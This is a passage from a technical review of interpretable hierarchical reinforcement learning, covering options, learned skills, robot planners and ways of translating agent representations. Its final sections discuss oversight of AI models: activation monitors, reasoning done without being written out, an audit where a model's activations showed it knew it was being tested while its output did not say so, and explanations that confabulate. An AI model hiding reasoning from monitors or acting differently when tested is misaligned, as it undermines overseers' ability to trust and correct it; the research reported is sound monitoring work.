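The first terms are the rewards the agent collects while the option runs. The last term is the value of the best next option in the state where the current one stops, discounted for the number of steps taken. If every option lasts one step, this is the ordinary equation for primitive actions.

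In the small DoorKey grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and $\gamma = 0.99$, we can calculate the values backwards from the goal:

| Option | Steps | Reward during the option | Discounted value of what follows | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | 5 | $0.99^4 = 0.961$ | 0 | 0.961 |
| Open the door | 6 | 0 | $0.99^6 \times 0.961$ | 0.904 |
| Fetch the key | 2 | 0 | $0.99^2 \times 0.904$ | 0.886 |

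The value of 0.886 matches the value for thirteen primitive actions in the first section because these options happen to make up the shortest route.

With only these three options, the agent never has more than one to choose from. Suppose we add a fourth, "put the key down". An agent that has just fetched the key could then open the door, worth 0.904, or put the key down. Putting it down takes one step and picking it up again takes another, so that option is worth $0.99^2 \times 0.904$, or 0.886. The agent opens the door, and a person can read both that choice and the alternative the agent rejected.

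An agent that doesn't know these values can learn them by moving its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new result:

$$Q(s, o) \leftarrow Q(s, o) + \alpha \left[ R + \gamma^{k} \max_{o'} Q(s', o') - Q(s, o) \right]$$

Here $R$ is the discounted reward from the run and $s'$ is the state where it ended. In the simplest version of this method, each successful attempt passes information about the goal back by one decision. This information therefore reaches the start after three successes with options and thirteen with primitive actions. Researchers used options for this faster learning long before anyone wanted to interpret them.

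### Subtasks written by designers

In Lyu and colleagues' work, designers described the first room of Montezuma's Revenge by six locations and whether the player has the key, and wrote the rules for how moving changes these. Each subtask is a pair of symbolic states, one in which it may start and one in which it ends. A separate program checks from the image whether either state holds, for example by testing whether the outlines of the player and the key overlap. The names therefore have definitions that a computer can check.

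A planner puts subtasks in order, and a neural network learns to carry out each one. The network receives a reward of 1 for reaching the end state and loses 1 if the player dies. The upper level's reward depends on how reliable each subtask is. It loses 100 points for a subtask that succeeded in fewer than 90% of its last 100 attempts, and 10 points for a reliable one. Deducting points even for reliable subtasks favours short plans. The planner then looks for a plan with a higher total than the last one, so it stops using subtasks that the network can't learn.

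The designers listed thirteen subtasks, of which the network learned ten and the final plan used seven. The agent reliably reached the room's full score of 400 after about 1.5 million samples, while an earlier two-level agent, whose subtasks were tied only to objects, still did not after 2.5 million. The success rate for one subtask, reaching the left side of a rotating skull, rose to 90% and then fell back to zero because training was unstable. The subtask's name and definition stayed the same, so a person also needs to know how often a named action currently works.

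Lyu and colleagues make a qualitative case for interpretability, using plots of how the agent learned each subtask. They did not test whether readers understood the agent better.

Designers can also leave the agent to learn the effects of its actions. *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Using Inductive Logic Programming* (Xu and Fekri, 2021) used an environment of rooms with keys and locks, much like a larger DoorKey. People provided the properties that make up the symbolic state, such as the robot's room and the status of each lock, and the agent learned the effects of actions as logical rules from experience. Each subtask was to enter a particular neighbouring room, and it ended when the robot was inside. People therefore still decided where one action ended and the next began, because they decided what counted as a separate state. The agent used data 30% to 40%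 more efficiently than earlier methods.

### Skills discovered from experience

Designers can't list useful actions for a task they don't understand well. Many researchers therefore have the agent discover its own options, often before it has any particular task. DIAYN rewards an agent for skills that lead to distinguishable states. This can produce varied behaviours, but the differences need not be ones people care about. Two skills might differ mainly in the angle of a robot's elbow. Lyu and colleagues similarly object that eigenoptions, which are derived from how an environment's states connect to each other, can help an agent explore but are difficult to interpret.

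One remedy is to let the agent discover the actions while people define the states. *Learning Temporally Extended Skills in Continuous Domains as Symbolic Actions for Planning* (Achterhold, Krimmel and Stueckler, 2022) tested this with Lights Out, a puzzle on a five-by-five board. Pressing a field switches it and its direct neighbours on or off, and the aim is to turn every field off. A robot arm has to press the fields, but nobody tells it that pressing is useful. It receives only the board's state, $z$, and a fixed number of skills to learn, $K$. A skill stops when the board changes or time runs out.

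A skill $k$ that takes the board from $z_0$ to $z_T$ earns

$$R(k) = \log \frac{q(z_T \mid z_0, k)}{\sum_{k'} q(z_T \mid z_0, k')} + \log K$$

where $q$ is the agent's learned prediction of what each skill will do to the board. With 25 skills, one whose result is fully predictable and different from all the others earns $\log 25$, or 3.22. If another skill produces the same result, the reward drops to 2.53, and if all 25 do, it is zero. The agent therefore has an incentive to learn a separate skill for each possible move.

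The learned skills solved the puzzles with high success rates, and Achterhold and colleagues also demonstrated them on a real robot. The skills are numbered, but a person can easily label "skill 7" after seeing which lights it switches. This works because each skill ends when the board changes, and people chose the board as the state abstraction. If the abstraction meant nothing to people, the same method would produce skills they couldn't interpret.

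### Actions taken from demonstrations

Demonstrations show what people do, but a recording doesn't mark where one action ends and the next begins. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* cuts each recording wherever a predicate about contact changes, such as when the robot grips or releases something. It then groups the pieces that have the same effects, so all the pieces that end with the robot holding a stick become one skill. Adding more predicates would cut the recordings into finer pieces, so the people who choose the predicates also decide how fine-grained the actions are.

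After 1,000 demonstrations, a planner using these skills solved at least 98% of new tasks in three of four simulated settings, including one where a robot makes and pours coffee. In the fourth, which involved pressing buttons with a stick, it solved 84%. A single network that imitated the demonstrations without separate skills solved between 0.2% and 24%. The planner could also simulate the results of its actions in advance, so the skills alone don't explain the difference. The demonstrations came mostly from hand-written programs, which produce tidier demonstrations than people do.

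Designed actions are the easiest to read because each is named and defined before training starts, but someone has to think of all of them. Discovered actions need the least human help but are the least certain to be readable. Demonstrations fall in between, since they show sensible actions but someone still has to name them. Language is attractive because it already has names for very many actions at every level of detail.

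### Short commands between a robot's planner and its motors

Most current work on language as a layer of actions is in robotics. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a command in words into movements for the robot's motors. In a two-level system, a vision-language model plans by breaking a request such as "clean up the kitchen" into short commands, which it passes on one at a time.

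Earlier systems such as SayCan had a language model choose from a fixed list of skills that the robot already had. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) credits them with making high-level decisions interpretable, but notes that they typically depended on externally defined skills. Newer controllers accept free text, so the planner can write commands that aren't on any list. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) notes that commands in words are flexible but can be ambiguous, code is precise but brittle, and pictures of the desired result are detailed but take a lot of computation to generate.

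Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, at Google DeepMind, treat the commands explicitly as options. Their planner $\pi_{\text{VLM}}$ writes a command $l$ from the instruction $I$ and its recent observations $\mathbf{o}$. The controller $\pi_{\text{VLA}}$ then chooses movements $a$ from the current observation $o_t$ and that command:

$$\pi(a \mid \mathbf{o}, I) = \int \pi_{\text{VLA}}(a \mid o_t, l)\, \pi_{\text{VLM}}(l \mid \mathbf{o}, I)\, dl$$

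The command stays fixed until a stopping condition holds. The planner then looks again and writes a new one. Hu and colleagues tested the design on ALOHA, a two-armed tabletop robot, mostly in simulation. Short tasks require one action, such as moving an object, and long tasks combine several. Reasoning tasks give indirect instructions, such as to put "the object you pour coffee in" on a plate. Each percentage is based on five tasks, with 200 trials per task. The real robot had to place each fruit on a plate of the same colour.

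| Design | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks | Fruit placed correctly by the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 70% | 25% | 51% | 3 of 15 |
| With a simple planner | 70% | 41% | 66% | 9 of 15 |
| With the best planner design | 78% | 67% | 81% | 12 of 15 |

The readable layer also made the robot much more successful on long tasks, which the controller couldn't manage alone because it had learned mainly from short recordings. In simulation, the best design received unrealistically exact information about which objects were touching. The real robot did well without that information, though it was tested in only five trials. When Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with another planner, controller and simulated robot, the success rate was 43% for the controller alone, 70% with a simple planner and 84% with the best design.

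A planner that reasoned before answering did better than one that didn't, but planner size had little effect. Adding a written description of the scene, based on the outlines of objects, to the image also improved results. People can read this description as the state behind each command, but it is not a bottleneck because the planner also receives the image.

The stopping condition affects what a log of commands means. In one version, the planner took over again after a fixed time, and Hu and colleagues recommend four to eight seconds. An entry such as "pick up the mug" then records only what the robot was trying to do, since the time may have run out before it had the mug. Another version used a success detector, a model that judges whether the command has been carried out. This method was consistently among the best and tolerated moderate detector errors, while having the planner guess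 in advance how long a command would take worked worst. The detector also makes the log more useful, because each finished entry comes with a judgement that the action succeeded.

The commands are useful only if the controller follows them. After Hu and colleagues trained one controller further on a single instruction, it responded poorly to other instructions, and the success rate of the whole system fell from 73% to 32%.

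*$\pi_{0.7}$* (Ai, Amin and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence, 2026) shows what a controller can do when it follows commands well. People "coached" the robot through tasks for which they had collected no robot data, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, with commands like "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a planner on these commands, without anyone demonstrating the movements, and the robot did roughly as well as it had with the coach. Success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on new ones.

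This division of labour has also reached factories. In Google DeepMind (2025), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 plans the task and gives Gemini Robotics 1.5 an instruction in ordinary language for each step. In November 2026, later versions of the two models ran a humanoid robot on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, one model kept track of the workflow while the other controlled the arms and hands. The robot picked metal brackets from bins and sorted them in the order the line needed. Its success rate was 96%, though Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials.

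### Choosing as a person would

An agent's actions can have names that people recognise even if the agent doesn't choose among them as a person would. Researchers have worked on human-like choices mainly in board games, where millions of recorded games show what people do in a given position.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) introduced Maia, a set of chess networks that predict human moves. They trained nine networks, each on about 12 million online games between players of similar strength. They measured move matching, the share of positions in new games where the network's first choice is the move the person played. Maia matched up to about 52% of moves, and each network did best on players near the level it had learned from. Conventional chess engines matched fewer, and limiting how far they looked ahead did not make them play like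 weaker people. No predictor can reach 100%, because people choose different moves in the same position. If 60% of players choose one move and 40% another, even a perfect model is right only 60% of the time.

Maia learns people's mistakes along with their good moves, so imitation alone limits its strength. One way around this is to reward an agent for good results and penalise it for departing from human play. Suppose $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a person would choose action $a$, according to an imitation network, and $Q(a)$ is the action's estimated value. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

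$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ is from $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For fixed values, the solution is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

For example, suppose people choose move A 70% of the time and move B 30% of the time, and the values are 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent picks B 32% of the time, close to the human rate of 30%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it picks B 54% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.01$, it nearly always picks B.

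Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, applied this idea to several games. In chess and Go, adding search with this penalty made the agent stronger than imitation alone and better at predicting human moves, probably because good players also look ahead, which a network that only imitates them can't fully reproduce. In Diplomacy, where seven players form and break alliances, the method predicted human moves as well as imitation did and played much better. So, up to a point, an agent can become both stronger and more human-like.

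In Diplomacy, playing like a person helps an agent cooperate with human players. An agent that trains only against copies of itself can develop conventions that people don't share, and it then cooperates badly with them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained agents called Diplodocus to play Diplomacy without conversation, using a penalty for departing from human-like play. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two of these agents had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a related method with a language model for negotiation. Over 40 online games, its average score was more than twice that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once.

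Later work on chess used search to match a person's skill level as well as their style. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, a system that learned from human games and looks further ahead in positions where people tend to think longer. Against players with a wide range of ratings, its strength was on average within 49 rating points of its opponent's. *Human Cognition-Inspired High-Level Decision-Making for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Dossa, 2024) combines imitation with reinforcement learning in video games. The resulting agent outperformed pure imitation and behaved in a more human-like way.

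These agents choose individual moves rather than named subtasks. The same penalty could apply to an upper level that chooses between subtasks such as "fetch the key" and "open the door", if there were enough recordings of people making such choices. Move matching also measures only how well a model predicts people, so it doesn't show how well they could predict the model.

### What happens beneath the name

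The main objection to named actions is that an unreadable network still carries them out, and it may do so in a way nobody would expect.

This can happen even in DoorKey. The agent can fetch the key directly in two steps, or walk around to the other side of the key and pick it up from there in seven. Both runs begin with the key on the floor and end with the agent holding it, so both appear in the log as "fetch the key". After the detour, opening the door takes five steps instead of six, but the whole route takes 17 steps instead of 13. The value of "fetch the key" falls from 0.886 to 0.851.

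Robots provide more serious cases. Ai and colleagues warn that a model trained on recordings of a robot always doing the same thing in a certain scene will often fail to follow its command and repeat the habit. They tested this by asking robots to put rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish bin. Their earlier models struggled, while $\pi_{0.7}$ did much better. When a controller repeats a habit instead of following its command, the log of what the robot is doing is wrong.

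$\pi_{0.7}$ can receive the overall task along with the current command, as can the controller in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026). A robot told to "pick up the peeler" might therefore do it differently depending on what it is going to peel. This is often sensible, but it means the command alone doesn't determine the behaviour.

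The usual response is to check the start and end conditions. Lyu and colleagues' agent checks them with its image program, and Hu and colleagues' robots use the success detector. A reliable checker that is separate from the controller would catch the robot that puts dishes in the rubbish. The checks can also cover things the action should not change, such as whether a door is still shut. A time limit catches some detours. For example, with a limit of four steps, the roundabout way of fetching the key would count as a failure.

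An end condition can still be too coarse. In *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning*, a robot grasps a stick to press buttons. `Grasped(robot, stick)` is true wherever the robot holds the stick, but the robot must hold it lower to reach distant buttons. The method therefore proposes an exact target state for each skill and tries others if the plan fails. When the researchers allowed only one proposal per step, performance fell in all four settings. A checker could compare the robot's result with the exact target, but the target is a list of numbers that few people would want to read.

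Ai and colleagues point out that the command "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle, so a second model can generate pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The controller receives these pictures with the command. A supervisor could inspect them before the robot moves, although the robot may not do what they show.

None of these checks covers everything that happens between the start and the end of an action. A robot can pick up a cup successfully and knock over a glass on the way. If the route matters, designers need conditions that apply throughout the action, such as keeping a minimum distance from people. The penalty for dying in Montezuma's Revenge is a simple example of such a condition. Designers can also use smaller actions with more frequent checks, but this makes the log longer and brings back some of the detail that named actions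 were meant to remove.

### Strategies that have no name

A fixed set of actions can also exclude the best way to do a task. Every option is a series of primitive actions, so an agent restricted to options can never do better than the best policy over primitive actions, and it may do worse. In the DoorKey grid, the three options still allow an optimal plan. But if the designers had defined "fetch the key" as ending on the far side of the key, the best plan available to the agent would take 17 steps, however long it trained. Designers can remove this limit by adding the primitive actions to the set, but the agent may then use them so often that the log becomes unreadable again.

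Free-text commands reduce this problem because a planner can combine words in new ways, but the controller still has to understand the command, and some movements are hard to put into words. Ai and colleagues mention the appearance of a neatly folded T-shirt as something language describes poorly.

The freedom to choose how to carry out a named action helps more. In Ai and colleagues' recordings, people used one of a small robot's arms to hold a bag open and the other to put a shirt in. When $\pi_{0.7}$ controlled a larger robot that had never done this task, it put the shirt in with a single arm, which suited the robot's longer reach. It also folded shirts with a vertical grip, although people had tilted the gripper on the smaller robot. It succeeded in 80% of folding attempts, about the same as experienced human operators using the larger robot for this task for the first time. A designer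 who had specified exactly how to carry out "put the shirt in the bag" would have ruled out the better method. The two objections therefore call for opposite remedies, because defining an action more tightly makes it more predictable but leaves the agent less room to improve on what people do.

An agent's goal can restrict it as much as its actions do. Lyu and colleagues compared two planning agents, both with a readable set of actions, in a taxi task where the reward for delivering a passenger kept shrinking until it was better just to collect a coupon. The agent whose designers had fixed delivery as the goal kept delivering. The other agent could choose any plan that increased its total reward, and it switched to the coupon.

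Penalising unusual choices has a similar drawback. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a famous move against the champion Lee Sedol that it estimated a person would choose about once in 10,000 times. Suppose the alternative is a move that half of all players would choose. With $\lambda = 0.1$ in the formula above, the agent prefers the unusual move only if its value is higher by more than $0.1 \times \ln 5{,}000$, or about 0.85. If values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, hardly any move is that much better, so this agent would almost never prefer such a move.

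## Leaving the agent its own representation and translating it

The agents described so far must use distinctions or actions that suit people, which can rule out the best way of doing a task. Designers can instead let training produce whatever representation works best and build something that translates it for people.

One reason to translate an agent's representation, rather than require it to be readable, is that a capable agent will tend towards compact representations. A code that nobody has to read can store more in less space and be easier to compute with. For example, engineers can train a drone to fly well much more easily than they can build one that explains each motor command. People also need an explanation only when they ask for one, whereas restricting the agent's representation affects every decision. In *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, Sreedharan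 and Kambhampati consider it unclear whether AI systems need symbols to decide well, but have no doubt that people expect to communicate with these systems in symbols. On this view, an agent could use another representation internally and translate it into symbols for people.

### Approving actions one at a time

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, came to the idea of translation while working on how to supervise agents. He proposed "approval-directed" agents, which learn to choose the action that a human overseer would rate most highly. The overseer reviews a small random share of the actions and gives each a score between −1 and 1. Other agents of the same kind can help the overseer, for instance by looking for faults in a proposed action.

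To judge a single action, the overseer needs to know the state in which the agent chose it. An agent that runs for months can't keep everything it observes, so it must choose what to store and in what form. Christiano's simplest version treats these choices as actions too. The agent can write a note or forget part of its history, and the overseer rates that like any other action.

Such notes stay readable, but they are an inefficient memory. The usual way to make memory more efficient is gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. Gradient descent would also change the format of the notes, since the error doesn't depend on whether a person can read them. Christiano thought that agents limited to readable representations would probably not match the best performance available, so he looked for a way to supervise an agent whose representations people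 can't read.

### Judging the decoded version

His answer is to train an encoder $E$, which turns an image $x$ into a compact code $z$, and a decoder $D$, which turns the code back into an image, $x' = D(E(x))$. The overseer judges whether $x'$ is a good reconstruction of $x$ and doesn't have to understand the code. These judgements define a loss, and training adjusts $E$ and $D$ to minimise it while keeping the code small. The code can then leave out details that the overseer doesn't expect to need. In DoorKey, it could omit the shade of the floor but not whether the door is locked.

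The agent also has to compute with its codes. Suppose people know how to carry out some transformation $F$ on ordinary images, such as turning a winter scene into a summer one, and the agent needs a function $f$ that does the same to codes. The overseer can supply both examples and ratings:

$$\text{example for } z:\ E(F(D(z))) \qquad\qquad \text{rating of } f:\ L(D(z),\, D(f(z)))$$

The system makes an example by decoding $z$, applying $F$ to the image and encoding the result. It obtains a rating by decoding the codes from before and after $f$ is applied and showing the overseer both images. If $f$ predicts the effect of opening the door in DoorKey, the overseer sees one picture with the door shut and another with it open. Christiano concludes that the overseer loses nothing by working through codes.

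The decoder lets the overseer judge each operation separately. Scoring only the agent's final results would avoid the decoding, but feedback could then take far too long, because an agent might use an observation months after making it. The encoder also lets the overseer correct the agent, because it can turn an edited picture back into a code for the agent.

The conclusion that nothing is lost depends on $D$ revealing everything in the code that affects the agent's later choices. A code might contain a detail that the decoder omits from the picture but $f$ still uses. The overseer would then approve a picture that looks right, and the training signal would do nothing to remove the hidden detail.

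### A ladder of representations

A readable version of an efficient code may also be very long, since one symbol could take many paragraphs of English to explain. Christiano therefore proposed building up to efficient codes in stages.

The lowest level, $S$, might contain snippets of text that a person can understand in five seconds. A human overseer, $H$, trains an agent, $A$, to work with them. Up to 1,000 snippets can form a message, in which one snippet refers to others. With repeated help from $A$, $H$ can work with a whole message. Together, $H$ and $A$ train an encoder that compresses each message into one symbol of a new language, $S^{+}$, and a more capable agent, $A^{+}$, that works in that language. $H$ and $A^{+}$ then do the same for messages written in $S^{+}$, which gives $S^{++}$.

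| Language | Snippets that one symbol may stand for | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | 1 | 5 seconds |
| $S^{+}$ | 1,000 | 83 minutes |
| $S^{++}$ | 1,000,000 | 58 days without a break |

Reading a state one level higher would take about 158 years, so people would never read a high-level state in full. They would unpack the part they needed and rely on lower-level agents for the rest. A mistake in a low-level encoder could affect every level above it. The scheme therefore offers a weaker kind of readability, in which a person queries the state through assistants instead of reading it.

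Christiano presented no experiments and wrote that it was "completely unclear" whether the proposal was realistic. He claimed only that he saw no inherent philosophical obstacle to overseeing agents that use efficient, incomprehensible representations.

### Asking a finished agent why

Other researchers leave the agent as it is and translate its representation after training. Sreedharan and Kambhampati describe how to do this in the user's vocabulary, using the game Montezuma's Revenge as an example. The agent climbs to the lowest platform, jumps over a skull and reaches the key. A user who doesn't know the game asks why the agent didn't just walk through the skull. The agent may work with pixels or the contents of the game's memory, so it has no ready explanation that refers to skulls.

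The user first supplies a vocabulary. For a concept such as "next to the skull", they choose some states where it is true and some where it is false, and a classifier learns the difference. If the agent's actions are too fine-grained to name, as with a robot's joint movements, people can label stretches of its behaviour as "pick up" or "put down". The explanation program then runs the user's alternative in the agent's own model of the game, where the player dies. It samples more states from that model, translates them into the user's terms and fits a symbolic description of what each action requires. The resulting explanation is that moving left requires the player to be away from the skull or to have a sword.

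The program needs to learn only the part of the model that is relevant to the question. If it samples only the first screen, the condition becomes "not next to the skull", because the player can't get a sword there. This condition is easier to understand, but a user would be wrong to apply it to the rest of the game.

This method can also detect when its vocabulary is incomplete. Suppose the user never mentioned the skull. Walking left would succeed in one sampled state and kill the player in another, although both had the same description in the user's terms. No condition in that vocabulary could explain the difference, so the program would prompt the user for more concepts. An agent with a concept bottleneck has no richer model to check its concepts against. How to elicit the *right* concept remains an open problem, though the program could highlight a relevant region of the screen and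 have the user name it.

The answer about the skull explains why the alternative was worse, but not how the agent chose its route. Sreedharan and Kambhampati consider explanations after the fact well suited to this comparison, and note that an agent may fail to use its own model correctly when making decisions. They also warn that a model poorly fitted because of too few samples or unreliable classifiers could give users false beliefs about both the task and the agent. They therefore recommend that the program estimate its confidence and tell the user when that confidence is low.

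### A map of the whole policy

A user who has watched thousands of steps may not know which one to ask about. An abstract policy graph gives an overview by grouping similar states and drawing arrows that show how often the agent moves from one group to another. In some earlier graphs, nobody could tell what the groups represented, and in others people had to write the vocabulary for describing them by hand. *ASAP* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2023) groups states by which features the policy relies on.

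Each group has an attention map $g$, with a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. To test a map, the method moves unimportant features back to their values in a baseline state $s_0$, normally the start of the task:

$$\hat{s} = g \odot s + (1 - g) \odot s_0$$

The symbol $\odot$ means feature-by-feature multiplication. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, the baseline is position −0.5 and velocity 0. Suppose the car is at position −0.3 with velocity 0.04, and the map assigns 0 to position and 1 to velocity. The masked state is then position −0.5 and velocity 0.04. If the policy chooses the same action in both states, it didn't need the position to make that choice.

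One network sorts states into groups and another layer produces the maps. They learn together from recorded states $s_i$ by minimising

$$\sum_i \lVert \pi(\cdot \mid s_i) - \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_i) \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, u_i) + \lambda_2 \lVert g_i \rVert_1$$

The policy doesn't change, and the squared difference penalises maps that change its choices. The divergence compares $u_i$, the probabilities that a state belongs to each group, with $p_i$, a sharpened version of $u_i$. This term pushes each state firmly into one group. The last term favours maps with few important features.

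For Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must flap to pass through gaps between pipes, the state has 12 features and the graph has 11 groups. The bird flaps mainly in two of these groups. In one, the bird is nearing a pipe. The height of the pipe's lower part matters most there, and the policy uses the bird's rotation but not its velocity. Bekkemoen and Langseth note that rotation is related to when the bird last flapped. They suggest that the policy may ignore velocity because a flap changes it instantly.

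They then replaced the policy with a single fixed action for each group. The table gives average rewards over 100 episodes and includes groups made from similar raw states for comparison.

| Task | Original policy | One action per ASAP group | One action per group of similar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −114 | −133 | −200 |
| Cart Pole | 500 | 500 | 44 |
| Acrobot | −73 | −96 | −500 |
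| Flappy Bird | 480 | 458 | 2 |
| Swimmer | 306 | 338 | 51 |

The ASAP groups clearly preserve most of what matters for choosing an action, but that doesn't make them readable. Two groups called "flap" and "don't flap" would reproduce the Flappy Bird policy perfectly without explaining it. ASAP's maps add information, but a neural network still assigns each state to a group. The maps also show which features matter without showing how the policy uses them, the same limitation that made importance maps misleading in Pong. Zero attention on every feature in a group means only that the policy acts as it would in the baseline state.

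Bekkemoen and Langseth chose the number of groups by inspecting several runs and did no user study. They acknowledge that the maps require understanding the features and don't suit non-experts.

Some evidence suggests that people recognise groups formed from an agent's internal features. Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, showed 15 people clips sorted by group and asked them to rate three statements about interpretability. Average ratings were above 4 out of 5 for all three statements in two games and for one of the three in another. But the grouping module was trained alongside the agent and passed the group's number to the policy, so it influenced the representation it was meant to describe.

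### Causal graphs over concepts

A policy graph shows what tends to follow what, but not what would happen if something were different. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) try to show this with causal graphs. Their main example is MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which two players gather resources, produce units and fight. Experts chose the concepts, which are counts of each side's units and buildings by type.

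CausalXRL replays an agent's games and records the counts whenever they change. For each pair of concepts, it fits a sum of many small decision trees to predict the change in one from the value of the other and the remaining counts. It then compares the predictions for a high and an average value of the possible cause, holding the remaining counts fixed. If at least 97.5% of the resulting estimates have the same sign, it draws an arrow from the possible cause to the other concept. One graph summarises all the games, and a local graph shows the estimated effects in a particular situation.

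In one situation, the blue side was building a barracks while the red side produced a heavy unit. The local graph had an arrow from blue barracks to more blue ranged units, and another from more blue ranged units to fewer red heavy units. A few steps later, a ranged unit from the new barracks destroyed a red heavy unit.

Eight experienced players predicted what would happen next in such situations. They answered all eight questions correctly with the local graphs, and four of eight when they instead had earlier states and scores for each feature's importance. The researchers call this evidence exploratory, which is right given so few answers. One player initially thought two arrows with opposite directions contradicted each other, and needed help to see that they represented a trade-off between producing two kinds of unit.

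CausalXRL also predicted agents' actions with 86% to 91% accuracy in four environments. It was more accurate than an ordinary decision tree in three of them, including a small version of MicroRTS, where the difference was 5.7 percentage points. In Cart Pole, it was 2.7 points less accurate. These tests used the environments' original features and the agents' actions, so they don't measure the accuracy of the unit-count graphs that the players read.

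Calling the arrows causal assumes that the recorded concepts include everything relevant, but unit counts leave out the units' positions, which matter in a battle. Some arrows may also reflect the game more than the agent, since any player needs a barracks to produce ranged units. Zhang and colleagues present the graphs as models of the policy's behaviour, not of its internal reasoning.

### Turning a language model's activity into text

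Researchers are now trying to directly translate the internal reasoning of large language models, many of which work as agents. These models often write out readable reasoning before acting, but they may be doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

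Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work. It now prioritises research that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's activations (the numbers its network computes internally). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move away from complete explanations by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Tools that turn activations into text already underlie monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

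One such tool closely resembles Christiano's encoder and decoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model. A verbalizer, $\mathrm{AV}$, turns an activation $h$ into a written explanation, and a reconstructor, $\mathrm{AR}$, turns the explanation back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) writes as

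$$\max_{\mathrm{AV},\, \mathrm{AR}} \ \cos\big(\mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h)),\, h\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

Christiano's overseer judges the part of the process that people can read. Here a computer compares the original activation with the reconstructed one and nobody rates the text, so the text can earn a high reward without being true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "the user is a nurse" for every activation that encodes a medical question. The reconstructor could learn that the phrase stood for a medical question and produce a good match, even though most of the users weren't nurses.

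The explanations were still useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations became more informative during training in three Claude models. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers used them to find cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its output didn't mention this. They checked the audit findings with independent methods. AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model also did better with these explanations than with other tools.

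Later work has found that more training is not always better. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) address the growth of unsupported claims, or confabulation, and argue that rewarding a single best reconstruction discards information. For example, one explanation might fit activations at −1 and +1 equally often, while another fits values spread smoothly around 0 with the same variance. The best single guess is 0 for both, with the same average squared error, so the reward cannot distinguish them. Their method, Flow-NLA, rewards the verbalizer for describing the whole range of activations that fit. In three families of open models, it kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of confabulation.

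In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether explanations could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled a model, and expose a silent fabrication. All scores rose early in training, but some fell with further training. Using activations from several layers and positions improved the results, and Bazzani and Mossing's extensions also reduced the number of false claims.

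Another approach produces single words instead of explanations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which identifies concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. A Jacobian measures how small changes in one set of numbers affect another, and the lens averages many of them to connect activations with words. Gurnee and colleagues can also alter the patterns the lens finds and observe the effect, which is a stronger test than checking whether a word sounds plausible. However, these patterns make up only a small part of the model's internal processing, and the readouts contain errors. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved lens that discards noisy data, filters out spurious words, and more reliably finds the intermediate steps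 in a model's reasoning.

### Fluent and wrong, or accurate and incomplete

The main objection to translating an agent's representation is that the translation can be fluent but wrong. Defenders of translation reply that a built-in vocabulary can be incomplete, which limits how well the agent can perform.

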